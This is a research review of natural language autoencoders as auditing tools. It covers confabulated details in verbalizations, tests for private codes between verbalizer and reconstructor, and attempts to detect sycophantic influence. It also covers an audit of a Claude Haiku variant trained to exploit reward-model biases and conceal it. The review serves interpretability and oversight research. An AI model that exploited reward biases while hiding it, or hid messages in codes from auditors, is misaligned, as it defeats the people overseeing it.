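When a verbalization names a person, a quotation or a plan, an auditor has to decide whether to believe it. NLAs write false details as fluently as true ones, so fluency doesn't help the auditor decide. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this problem using claims about the input, which anyone can check. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text. Claude Haiku 4.5 then extracted the checkable claims, sorted them by specificity, and compared each one with the text, though it occasionally misjudged a claim.

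Claims about themes were true more often than claims about specific details. For example, the NLA's verbalization of a passage on Korean historical records correctly gave the subject as records of the Joseon dynasty, but included a false claim that the passage mentioned the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", a set of court annals. Most false claims were, like this one, related to the passage. The overall rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training.

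### How much of a verbalization the text supports

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia et al., 2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each verbalization into individual claims and labeled each one as supported by the text, contradicted by it, or neither. It had to quote evidence for any claim it labeled supported or contradicted.

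In a separate test, another judge saw only the verbalization and had to pick the true 32-token continuation of the text from ten candidates.

| Target model | Claims the text contradicts or does not support | Share of the verbalization's tokens in such claims | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 75% | 98% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 68% | 97% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76% | 55% | 98% |
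| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% | 57% | 99% |

The first column overstates how many claims are wrong, because a claim that the text doesn't support may still be true of the model. If a verbalization for a Taboo copy contained the secret word "moon", this judge would count the word as unsupported, because the conversation never mentions the moon. But most unsupported claims are probably inventions, since these tests used ordinary models with no planted secrets.

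The last column shows that a mostly unsupported text can still be very informative. A reader who knows that a passage is about something like a Korean court, and roughly how it ends, can reject nine unrelated continuations without getting any names right. The extreme case is the NLA in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* that started from false summaries. Almost none of its claims were plausible, but it still reconstructed activations well.

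Lek and colleagues also trained three NLAs with the Anthropic recipe, on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus-v1.5-8B. The share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved. This agrees with the Carthage researchers' result on Qwen2.5-7B, where the share of plausible claims fell during reinforcement learning, but differs from the flat rate on the Claude models. The target models may explain this difference. The judges may also explain it, because a claim that is merely unsupported counts against an NLA in one study and may not in the other.

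The reported correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 between FVE and confabulation look stronger than they are. The confabulation index averages two measures, unsupported claims and writing defects, each relative to its level just after the warm start. Two quantities that both rise during a training run will also correlate strongly whether or not one causes the other.

### Why training keeps false details

Training may not remove false claims, even if true claims help reconstruction more. A simplified calculation, which again does not come from any of the papers, suggests why.

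Suppose a passage names a particular Korean king, which adds a component of squared length 0.01 to the activation beyond what all Korean kings share. If the verbalization mentions only "a Korean king", the AR can't supply that component, and an error of 0.01 remains. If the AV instead guesses a name and is right one time in four, the AR learns how reliable the guesses are, and it minimizes its average error by adding a quarter of the named king's component.

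| Verbalization | Remaining error |
|---|---|
| "A Korean king" | 0.0100 |
| A name, when the guess is right | 0.0056 |
| A name, when the guess is wrong | 0.0106 |
| A name, averaged over right and wrong guesses | 0.0094 |

Guessing reduces the error on average, even though three guesses in four are false. This calculation assumes that the components of different kings are unrelated. A guess that is right with probability q removes a fraction q² of the error, so guessing helps whenever q is above zero. As an AV gets better at earning the reward, it may therefore write more specific guesses, which would raise both FVE and the number of false claims.

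"Possibly King Jungjong" would convey the same information without presenting the name as certain, but it wouldn't improve the reconstruction. The extra word uses up a token, and the AR has already learned to discount the names.

Some false names also preserve part of the true one. Lek and colleagues give an example in which the text reveals the real name of a performer, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalization gives his full name as Kristopher Ellis, then his last name as Scott Gellell, then his full name as Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong and contradict each other, but two end much like "Grizzell", and together they convey to the AR that the text has just revealed somebody's unusual real name.

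*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post, tests how much the AR depends on such details. In an NLA trained for the post on Qwen 3.6-27B, about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the verbalizations had no support in the text. The experiment rewrote 400 verbalizations in two ways and passed them to the AR. Replacing the specifics with others of the same kind lowered FVE by 0.22 on average, while rewriting the topics and styles but keeping the specifics lowered it by 0.07. The gap was larger on Anthropic's released NLAs, where the drops were 0.39 and 0.10.

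The experiment shows that an AR gets much of the topic from names, so training gives an AV an incentive to keep writing names even when it can't read the right ones from the activation. The experiment doesn't quite establish the author's conclusion that false names carry most of the information, because it replaced true and false specifics together, and the tenth that were true could account for a large part of the loss. The replacements could also change the topic, as when "Bing Maps" became "Stripe Payment" in one sample.

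Both this post and Bazzani and Mossing report changes to the method that reduce false claims.

### Checking a single claim

An auditor who has the transcript can check any claim about the input against it. Other claims need a different kind of check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested two that don't require a transcript, using claims about the input because they knew which of those were true.

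#### Recurrence

The researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier verbalizations repeated a claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, so in practice the researchers give more weight to a specific claim when it appears at several tokens.

How far an auditor can trust a recurring claim depends on what share of all claims are false. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 claims are true, and that 60% of the true claims recur but only 20% of the false ones do. Then 12 true claims and 16 false ones recur. Keeping only the recurring claims raises the share of true ones from 20% to 43%, but a recurring claim is still more likely to be false than true.

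Neighboring verbalizations are also not independent evidence. The same AV produces them all from similar activations, so a wrong guess at one token may well recur at the next. For example, the word "book" kept appearing in verbalizations for Taboo copies that hid other words. A comparison with other copies exposed that error, which recurrence could not have done.

A claim that doesn't recur may still be true. In the analogy experiment by Blasi Núñez and colleagues, the right answer disappeared almost completely from one token to the next. A test based on recurrence will therefore mistake a secret that the model represents at a single token for a fabrication.

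#### Deletion

The other check uses the AR. If a claim describes the activation correctly, deleting it should make the reconstruction worse. The researchers deleted claims one at a time and measured the change in error. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones.

These trends appear only in aggregate and are noisy on individual transcripts, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the AR a weak verifier of single claims. Overlap between claims is one likely reason. Deleting a true claim barely affects the reconstruction if the rest of the paragraph implies it, just as the word "formal" added little once a description contained "court judgment". But the reconstruction can get much worse without a false claim if that claim was the only sentence that conveyed the topic.

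Šekrst and Geld draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. If the reconstruction error measured truth, they argue, false claims related to the text would be as worthless as unrelated ones. The observed order fits the view that the error measures how close a claim's wording comes to the right region of the vector space, and that true claims do best only because they usually come closest. They also take the flat rate of false claims as evidence that training contains no real pressure toward accuracy.

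This seems right about single claims, and an auditor can't use the deletion test to decide whether to believe one. But closeness and truth go together on average, so the test may still be useful for comparing large sets of claims, such as those from two versions of an NLA.

SAEs can partly check verbalizations without relying on the AR. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between verbalizations and the SAE features active on the same activation. But these features tend to represent broad concepts, so they can support a verbalization's theme without confirming the names or quotations in it.

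### Tests for hidden codes

All of this assumes that the AR interprets a verbalization roughly as a person would. If the AV and AR had developed a private code, the English meaning of a claim would not matter. Paraphrasing, shuffling and translation tests on the Claude NLAs found little sign of such a code. The tests lowered FVE slightly, and this loss did not grow during training, although it should have if a code were developing.

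Two other rewrites did lower FVE substantially. One made the verbalizations coherent by removing contradictory statements, and the other compressed them to two or three sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't count these losses as evidence of a code, because both rewrites remove information. That is a fair reading, but at least one of any two contradictory statements is false, and the loss from removing contradictions suggests that the AR had been using conflicting guesses, such as the performer's three names. An auditor who removes contradictions from a verbalization may therefore lose some of the information it conveys.

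Denamganaï ran similar tests on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, using 60 conversations. Another model reworded each verbalization without changing its meaning. He compared how far this moved the AR's output with how far replacing the verbalization with one from a different conversation moved it. The median rewording moved the output 2.1% as far as the replacement did, much less than he had expected.

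Shuffling the words reduced performance by 15.2%. He takes this to mean that any convention the pair shares lies in word order, not word choice. A simpler explanation is that shuffled English loses much of its meaning for any reader.

Unlike the average rewording, about 5% moved the output by more than a quarter of the distance to another conversation, and nothing in their text identifies them. The AR also did slightly better with replacement words from the AV's own candidates than with the outside model's words, when both changed the same amount of text. So there may be a little private usage, but not enough to explain why verbalizations contain so many false claims.

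### Picking the right activation and describing it correctly

Identification means finding which activation a text belongs to, while discrimination means telling true from false descriptions of the same activation. Training an NLA rewards only something close to identification, because the loss never compares a true description with a false one. Auditors mostly need discrimination, since they already know which activation they are reading.

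Chalnev's descriptions almost always identified the right activation out of 1,000 candidates. He took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip was working, not that the descriptions were good.

Šekrst and Geld use an invented verbalization to explain how reconstruction error can be low whether or not every claim in a verbalization is true. The verbalization says that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may already be all the AR needs to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the remark about softening bad news would leave the error unchanged. Replacing it with the false remark that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the error only as far as the new words happened to shift the reconstructed vector.

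Their example is a limiting case, as they acknowledge. In practice, the remark about bad news might well help the AR. We therefore need to measure how much more credit a true claim receives than a false one.

#### A test with edited verbalizations

Denamganaï measured it on the same Qwen2.5-7B NLA. He took 40 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real user-chatbot conversations, and generated one verbalization for an activation near the end of each. He then compared texts by using the AR to turn each one into a vector, and the text whose vector was closer to the actual activation scored higher. This setup favors the NLA, because the AR was trained alongside the AV and the comparison uses the true activation.

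For identification, the alternatives were verbalizations of other conversations, eight for each of the 40. For discrimination, another model inserted a false claim into the original verbalization and left the rest unchanged. A judge checked whether each edit had changed the meaning, and only 48% of the attempts with one claim had done so. As a control, Denamganaï replaced single words mechanically, without targeting a particular claim.

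| Rival text | How often the original won |
|---|---|
| Verbalization of another conversation | 100% (320 of 320) |
| Original with one claim made false | 60.2% |
| Original with one word replaced mechanically | 48% to 51% |

The 60.2% comes from 35 conversations and has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, so its 95% interval, from 47% to 73%, includes the 50% expected from guessing. The original did slightly better against the false claims than against any of the six kinds of mechanical replacement, so there may be a weak preference for the true version. Falsifying two or four claims instead of one made no clear difference, but those versions also differed from the original by only one or two words.

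The false versions were still readable to the AR. Denamganaï used them to pick the right activation out of all 40 and succeeded 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the originals, so the false claims made almost no difference to how well a verbalization identified its activation.

#### Trademark and copyright

One verbalization in the test made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. The rival was identical except that it had "copyright" in place of "trademark". These are different areas of law, but the two texts are nearly the same input to the AR, which turns them into nearly the same vector.

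The AR's reconstruction typically lies about 22 degrees away from the true activation. A one-token edit moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, but almost perpendicular to the existing error (at 87.8 degrees), so the size of the error barely changes. If the edit moved the reconstruction directly away from the activation, the error would grow to 23.6 degrees and the original verbalization would score clearly better.

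In a space with thousands of dimensions, this is what one would expect of a small change that has nothing in particular to do with the error. For angles this small, Pythagoras' theorem gives a good approximation of the result:

√(22² + 1.6²) ≈ 22.06 degrees

Making one claim in a verbalization false increases the reconstruction error by about 0.06 degrees, which is also the average Denamganaï measured for alternative verbalizations with one false claim. Using a verbalization of another conversation increases the error by almost 24 degrees. Light rewordings that keep every claim true increase it by 1.78 degrees, about thirty times as much as the false claim, though they also change more words.

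The same angles show how much a correct word reduces the training error. For unit vectors, an angle of 22 degrees gives an error of about 0.146, and another 0.06 degrees adds roughly 0.0008, or half of one percent. Writing "copyright" for "trademark" therefore increases an AV's error only slightly, and the difference will usually be too small for GRPO to learn from.

#### How far the result can be trusted

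The test's most serious problem is that it treats the original verbalization as true. Lek and colleagues found that the text failed to support 93% of the claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA. They used different texts, but if the rate is anywhere near that high for chatbot conversations, many of the edits replaced one false claim with another, and the AR should show no preference between them.

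This could account for the whole result. Suppose that only a fifth of the edited claims were originally true, and that the AR always preferred the original in those pairs and chose at random in the others. The original would win 20% + 40% = 60% of the time, as Denamganaï observed. Repeating the test with edits only to claims that the transcript confirms would settle whether this is the explanation, and would require no training.

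This objection applies less to the angles. One-token edits moved the reconstruction by an average of only 1.6 degrees across the conversations, and the reconstruction was already off by 22 degrees, so the reward for getting one word right is probably small too.

The test also used just one small NLA and one random seed. All the rivals were edits of text the AV had written, so none was a false claim that the AV produced by itself. Every claim concerned the input, so a person with the transcript could probably have judged them all, although Denamganaï has not run that comparison. The test doesn't show whether claims about what a model plans or believes would be easier or harder for an NLA to get right.

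The AR's output may also contain more information about truth than the angle reveals. Denamganaï trained a simple classifier on that output, and it distinguished original verbalizations from altered ones 90% of the time, compared with 53% using the angle. However, these alterations were rewordings that kept the meaning, so the classifier may have learned to detect another author's style. He has not yet tested it on false claims.

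### Facts that differ from their rivals by one word

Audits often depend on a single word. For example, a model may have learned to promote one company but not its competitor, or to hide "ship" but not "boat". The AR's poor performance on edited texts doesn't mean that the AV will get such a word wrong. The AV reads the activation itself, so it can write different words for two models or two inputs if their activations differ.

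Lek and colleagues tested this more directly, with pairs of closely related texts that have different answers to the same question. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" use the same words, but the answer to "Who lent the book?" is different. A judge answered such questions from the verbalization of the right text and then from the verbalization of the other text in the pair. If the verbalizations contained only the fact that somebody lent a book, the judge would do equally well with either one.

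Just after the warm start, the correct answer was roughly two to three times as probable with the right verbalization as with the other one. Within a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, the ratio rose to between three and eleven, depending on the target model. So the verbalizations got better at distinguishing near twins during the same training, even as their unsupported claims increased.

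This is encouraging, but the questions covered properties such as topic, sentiment, tense and whether a name occurs. Many texts in the training data differ in these ways, so an AV gets far more practice at reporting them than at distinguishing one company from its closest competitor.

The Taboo results don't fill this gap. Torrielli and colleagues found a copy's own secret word far more often than another copy's, but the secret words were moon, ship and snow, which have little in common. An NLA that conveyed only "some kind of vessel" and filled in the most likely word would have passed the test for "ship".

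A better test would train three copies of one model, each to hide a different word ("ship", "boat" or "ferry"), give each copy the same neutral prompts, and count all three words in its verbalizations. If "ship" appeared more often than "ferry" in the verbalizations of the copy that hides "ferry", an auditor would know to trust the category but not the word. The test should also include the original model, because an AV may produce one of the words more often regardless of the activations it is given, as happened with "book".

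Without such a test, an auditor who reads that a model is promoting a particular airline should probably treat the promotion as the finding and the airline's identity as a guess. They can then list the obvious competitors and, without using the NLA, see how the model treats each one in conversation. If the preference doesn't show in the model's replies, they can train a linear probe on prompts about each company and apply it to the activation that produced the claim.

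## Whether verbalizations show why a model acted

If a user writes that they would choose option C and the model then chooses C, a verbalization that mentions the preference and the answer only repeats what is in the transcript. The auditor wants to know whether the model would have chosen C anyway. That requires a second run without the user's preference, and the verbalizer receives nothing from that run.

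### Why the reward can pass over a cause

Once a verbalization mentions the user's preference and the coming answer, the AR can reconstruct the activation components for both. Adding that the preference caused the answer reduces the reconstruction error, and so raises the reward, only if activations differ between cases where the model gave in to the user and cases where it already agreed.

If they do differ, the simplified model from earlier gives a rough estimate of how much the statement reduces reconstruction error. Suppose, as an invented example, that the language model gives way in half of such conversations and that giving way adds a component with a squared length of 0.002. Stating whether the model gave way then removes an error of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.002, or 0.0005. If one training activation in a hundred comes from such a conversation, the average gain is 0.000005, compared with 0.01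 for naming a formal register in the earlier example.

The AV could also earn this reward without mentioning a cause. A model that has just abandoned its own view may be less certain of its answer, and a description of that uncertainty might be enough for the AR to reconstruct the activation. The auditor would then have to infer the cause from that description.

### Opinions that change an answer

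In the blog post *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*, Jai Sood (2026) tested this on the two smaller NLAs in Anthropic's release, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model. The coding agent Claude Code implemented and ran the experiments.

Sood asked the model each question twice, once plain and once with an added influence. The influence could be a short biography with a stated preference, a claim that most people in a survey chose a certain option, or four other questions whose answers were all the same letter. Sood counted the model as swayed if its answer changed to the option the influence favored. Most tests used 200 questions per run from GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international survey questions. Sood kept only opinion questions, so that a changed answer could not be a corrected mistake.

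The AV described the activation at the last token of the influenced prompt, just before the answer. Sood then trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in the verbalizations and tested it on unseen questions. The scores are AUROC values, which here give the chance that a randomly chosen swayed case ranks above a randomly chosen unswayed one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The verbalizations scored 0.98 or higher at revealing the model's answer. They scored 0.81 and 0.92 at revealing the direction of the influence in the two survey runs where Sood could measure it. They were far worse at revealing whether the influence had changed the answer.

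| Evidence used to predict whether the model was swayed | Biography with a preference | Claim about most people |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer alone | 0.616 | 0.579 |
| The verbalization | 0.601 | 0.577 |
| A linear probe on one dimension of the activation | 0.490 | 0.765 |
| A linear probe on more of the activation | 0.683 | 0.859 |

An auditor who already knew the answer would have gained nothing from these verbalizations. For the claim about most people, a single dimension of the activation predicted whether the model was swayed much better than the whole verbalization did, so the AV's input contained useful information that the classifier could not extract from its output. On the Qwen model, even the question's text was a better predictor than the verbalization, at 0.614.

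The samples are small. The claim about most people swayed the Qwen model in 23% of trials, or about 46 cases if each question supplied one trial. The standard error of an AUROC would then be about 0.05. Noise of that size could explain the gap between 0.601 and 0.683, but not the much larger gap between 0.577 and 0.859.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the model represents having been influenced. The probe may have detected that the model was unsure about a question and therefore easier to sway. An auditor could still use that signal, but a faithful verbalization of it would mention uncertainty and not the survey.

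The result was different on a set of prompts designed to elicit sycophancy, or agreement with whatever the user believes. There, the verbalizations predicted whether the model was swayed, with scores of 0.83 to 0.92. Sood attributes this to an easier dataset, because it contains only 32 distinct claims and the influence worked in 47% of trials. That is plausible, since different prompts share so much wording, but the failure on the survey questions still may not extend to every kind of influence.

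#### Adding the missing sentence

To find out why the link was missing, Sood took 200 verbalizations from the sycophancy set for each NLA and appended either a true sentence, stating that the user's opinion had moved the model, or a false one, stating that the model had reached its own conclusion. The AR's reconstruction was no better with the true sentence than with the false one. Both sentences made the reconstruction worse than an unrelated sentence of similar length did.

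Sood infers that training never rewarded the AV for reporting the link, and that no verbalizer trained this way should be able to recover it. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. These verbalizations already predicted swaying well, so stating the link explicitly may have added little. The AR had also probably seen few sentences of this kind during training, and it may not have been able to use one at the end of a text, where the last token normally appears.

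A fairer test would let the AR learn to use the sentence. Researchers could train one copy of the AR on verbalizations with true statements about swaying and another on the same verbalizations with randomly assigned statements. If the first copy reconstructed new activations no better than the second, the information would not help reconstruction.

#### A judge that missed a planted word

Word counts can miss clues that a reader would understand. A language model judge might catch them, and Sood tested one before relying on it. Sood gave the judge pairs of verbalizations from cases where the model gave the same answer but was swayed in only one, and asked it to pick the swayed case. The judge did well when Sood added a sentence naming the influence, but much worse on the unedited verbalizations.

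Sood then planted a word in every verbalization from a swayed case and in none of the others. The judge picked correctly 43.0% of the time for the Qwen model and 70.5% for the Gemma model, compared with 50% for guessing. Sood therefore dropped the judge from the other experiments.

This is a good reason to test judges with planted evidence, but the test may have been unfair. A judge can't tell from an odd word in one of two texts which text comes from the swayed case unless it has seen labeled examples. Sood accepts that the setup could be at fault.

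### A misleading mark

Bazzani and Mossing gave their judge labeled examples in the hint-influence test, which was used to determine whether a misplaced black square caused Qwen3-8B's error on the last of 31 questions. The questions come from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. Qwen3-8B answered the last question five times with the misleading square and five times without it, and the researchers dropped items where fewer than four of the five answers agreed.

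The final set had 438 errors that the square had caused and 438 that it had not, matched for question difficulty. For each error, Claude Opus 4.8 read a verbalization from the last square and 48 labeled verbalizations from other items, then estimated the probability that the square had caused the error.

The AUROC of these estimates stayed flat after the first 100 iterations of reinforcement learning, and Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the activations lack the information.

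Sood's probes found a signal that the verbalizations lacked, so the AV may also have missed one at the squares. But Sood probed the last token before the answer, and the square comes earlier, when the model may not have settled on an answer. A probe trained on the activations at the 876 squares would show whether they contain a signal that the AV could have verbalized.

Asking about the influence directly hasn't solved the problem so far. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* tested activation oracles on three tasks that they couldn't solve by paraphrasing nearby text, and the oracles scored at or near chance on all three. In one task, the target model's written reasoning justified an answer that it had switched to suit the user. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a related forum post, reports that a probe separated sycophantic from other responses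 with a score of 0.77, but this score comes from the probe's own training data, so the true figure is probably lower.

### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

Planted opinions and squares are artificial, but in *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behavior in mostly real conversations and then edited the prompts to find its cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a function called randomNum and gave the wrong output range in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had evidently caused it.

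The researchers built a prediction task from thousands of such experiments. A language model reads the transcript and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change the behavior's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They used only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15, to keep the answers clear.

Some predictors could also use an NLA up to five times, reading as many as 32 tokens each time. The table shows their AUROC on 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma-3-27B.

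| Predictor | Transcript only | Transcript and NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.808 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.812 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.654 |

The NLA's verbalizations didn't help any predictor, and they made Gemini's predictions much worse. Activation oracles and SAEs didn't help either. The result was the same on Qwen3-8B. It also held when the predictor received the verbalizations of every token in a short transcript, so a poor choice of tokens can't explain it.

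#### What the verbalizations contained

Karvonen and colleagues checked 479 cases in which the edit changed Gemma's behavior. The verbalizations that the predictor chose to read stated the causal link in only three cases (0.6%). Reading every token raised this to only 1.2%. The verbalizations usually described both the prompt feature and the behavior, but the predictor had to infer whether they were connected.

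Weaker hints were more common. A judge found at least one in 47% of cases where the edit mattered and 30% of cases where it did not. But the transcript given to the predictor already contained most of this evidence, and adding the hints to its estimate raised the AUROC by only 0.001.

A true description can even suggest the wrong cause. In one conversation, a user asked about streamers' goals on the video site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma filled in "xqc". That name was the default value for a different tool in the prompt, and replacing the default eliminated the behavior. xQc is a famous streamer, and the verbalizations described giving examples of famous streamers. The predictor concluded that the default didn't matter and lowered its probability estimate from 0.56 to 0.32.

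The NLA generally made Claude Opus 4.8 more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Claude's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% when the edit had an effect and rose from 74% to 81% when it did not. Claude may have assumed that if the verbalizations didn't mention a cause, there was none. That inference is unreliable in an audit, because the verbalizations almost never state a cause even when one exists.

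#### How far the result applies

The transcript alone is a strong baseline in this test because the cause is usually a visible feature of the prompt. A verbalization that names a Taboo copy's secret word, however, adds information the transcript lacks. Karvonen and colleagues think this difference explains why the same tools do well on deliberately trained models but gave no advantage here.

Most of the behaviors were also simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. The researchers suggest that a model may represent a sophisticated plan, such as fooling a grader, more clearly. They still recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

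They also looked at four case studies from the Anthropic paper, including the English prompts that Claude answered in Russian. They described each behavior, without its cause, to two Claude models trained before the paper appeared, and asked for five possible explanations. For each behavior, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. This weakens the argument that an NLA leads auditors to ideas they would not otherwise have had. But people who knew the causes wrote the descriptions and may have included details that hinted at them. An auditor given a list of guesses must also still find out which one is right.

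### Calculations with no written steps

Another kind of cause is a hidden calculation, which the prompt doesn't contain. Hu and Greenblatt (2026), in *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?*, gave about 900 competition math problems to Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Each prompt had ten worked examples of the format and stated the problem five times. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps.

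The released NLAs verbalized the activation at the last token before the answer. Five instances of Claude Opus 4.7 graded whether each verbalization revealed the answer, the method, the intermediate values, or a line of reasoning that led to the answer. Gemma solved 15% of the problems and Llama 18%. There may be no reasoning to find when a problem is far too hard, so the researchers focused on the 123 easiest problems, of which Gemma and Llama each solved 45.

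One of the best verbalizations was Gemma's for a problem about the slope of a line through two points. It included the slope formula, the value 14/7 and the final answer, 2. Most verbalizations were much less coherent. They often contained the model's answer among several other numbers, or a suitable method among irrelevant ones. Of Gemma's 763 wrong answers on the full set, only two had a verbalization that clearly suggested the mistake.

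Even a coherent verbalization might be a guess, because the AV could invent a method that connects the type of problem with the likely answer. The math test by Bazzani and Mossing has the same weakness.

Hu and Greenblatt compared reconstructions to test whether verbalizations contain the model's real intermediate steps. If they do, the AR should rebuild the activation more accurately from a verbalization than from a text invented using only the problem and the model's answer. Reconstructions from the real verbalizations were no better than could reasonably be expected from invented ones.

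The ARs were inaccurate on these problems, so this doesn't prove that the AV was guessing. For 29 of the 39 easy problems that Qwen solved, a constant guess came closer to the activation than the AR did. Changing a key number in a problem also made almost no difference to how well the NLA's reconstruction matched. With an AR this imprecise, the AV may get no reward for stating a correct intermediate value, just as the AR in Denamganaï's test barely distinguished "trademark" from "copyright".

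### Steering with an edited verbalization

Better causal evidence comes from changing the model's activation and observing what it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the couplet that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to end in "rabbit". They took the verbalization from the end of the first line and changed everything related to the rhyme, so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". The AR turned both versions into vectors, and the researchers subtracted the original from the edited one to get a direction, Δ. They then added this direction to the real activation h at that token:

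h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

Steering means adding a vector to an activation while the model runs, to push the activation in a chosen direction. The number α sets the vector's length relative to the activation's. At an α of 0.5 or more, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The method succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

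This could have happened without any plan. The edited text contained "mouse", so the added vector may simply have made that word more likely. So the researchers ran another experiment in which the edit didn't mention the behavior they wanted to change.

Researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The verbalizations at the formula's last token described even numbers as rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in these texts, averaged the resulting directions over five verbalizations, and added the average at that token only. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they added a random vector, and it always answered with a number.

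#### What steering establishes

These experiments show that the AR can turn an edit in English into a direction that changes the model's behavior in a related way. This would be unlikely if the words in a verbalization had nothing to do with the activation. The reward experiment is the more convincing of the two, because neither "reward" nor "penalty" names a type of number.

But a direction can change behavior even if the model was not using it before. Bazzani and Mossing made Qwen3-8B write about chosen concepts by adding vectors to its activations on unrelated texts. So even if adding "mouse" produces a mouse, that doesn't prove the model had planned a rabbit. Removing "rabbit" without suggesting another animal would test this more directly. If the model then chose various other endings, a plan for "rabbit" had probably caused the original one.

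The reward experiment has a similar gap. Without the formula, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number, as the user asked. Any change that made the formula harder to use could therefore have restored odd answers, whether or not the model now represented even numbers as penalized. A random vector is a weak control because it may not affect the formula's representation. A more demanding test would start with a prompt that penalizes even numbers and edit "penalty" to "reward". A switch to even numbers would be harder to explain as disruption, because the model's default answer is odd.

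Hu and Greenblatt show why the choice of control matters. Gemma was asked for the smallest n for which 2ⁿ + 1 and 2ⁿ − 1 are both composite (not prime), and answered 561. Its verbalization mentioned Carmichael numbers, a type of composite number of which 561 is the smallest. When they removed this mention and steered Gemma with the difference between the reconstructions of the original and edited text, Gemma answered correctly.

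That is only weak evidence that they had found the mistake. Across 65 promising problems, steering with a problem's own edit corrected 11 answers, and steering with the edit from a random other problem corrected 10. Almost any disturbance seems to have been enough to change some of the answers. An edit taken from another verbalization is a more realistic comparison than a random vector, which might not have revealed this.

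The Anthropic results also depend on details of the setup. The even answers varied with the size of the reward and with small changes to the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the behavior through the public version of the model. On the couplet, replacing the activation with the one the AR produced from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently made Claude Haiku 3.5 write "mouse" when the NLA was trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. A failed edit may therefore mean only that the NLA was trained at the wrong layer.

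When an auditor suspects that something in the prompt, such as a user's opinion, influenced the model's action, the simplest test is to remove it and run the model several more times. Steering is more useful when the prompt can't be cleanly edited to remove the suspected cause, such as the model's belief that it is being tested. The auditor can edit the belief out of the verbalization, steer with that edit, and compare the effect with that of equally large edits from other transcripts.

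## What verbalizers have found in audits

A verbalization can help an auditor even if it proves nothing, as long as it suggests where to look and the auditor can check the suggestion another way. Tests on models with a known hidden trait measure how often this works. Nobody knows in advance what an audit of a production model should find, so the reliability of each finding depends on the check that followed it.

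### An audit with a known answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran complete audits of the Claude Haiku 3.5 variant that exploits supposed reward-model biases and hides that it does so. The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers gave it different combinations of tools for talking to the variant, searching training data, and reading activations with an NLA or an SAE. Each audit ended with a report on the root cause of the variant's behavior and the individual quirks the agent had found. The researchers chose Sonnet 4.6 because it had no knowledge of the earlier paper about this variant, so it could not answer from memory.

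In previous experiments, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the variant, including the documents about the invented Oxford study, but failed with an SAE that wasn't trained on those documents. The first kind of SAE may work mainly as a search engine for incriminating text, which limits its use if the text is very rare or doesn't exist. This time, the researchers trained both the SAE and the NLA only on generic data, at the same layer.

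Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports. To win, a report had to establish that the variant knew of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. It could name the Oxford study, find the relevant training data, or point to internals in which the variant labeled its own behavior as reward-model bias. The researchers added this last option because an older version of the grader had scored such reports too low. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the grader's results matched theirs, then froze the rubric.

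The addition is reasonable, but it probably helps NLAs more than SAEs. An NLA can write the phrase "known reward model biases", and an agent that quotes it has most of what the rubric requires. A stricter rubric might also require the agent to use the claim, for example by predicting a quirk it had not yet seen.

Anthropic gives the success rates for agents without training data, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the other conditions compared.

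| Training data the agent could search | Without an NLA | With an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3% of audits succeeded | 12% to 15% succeeded |
| Pretraining and post-training data | Worse than with pretraining data alone | Higher success rate |
| Pretraining data only | Search alone did well | No benefit |

The rate of under 3% includes agents that had other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help in any condition, because they revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the concept of reward-model bias.

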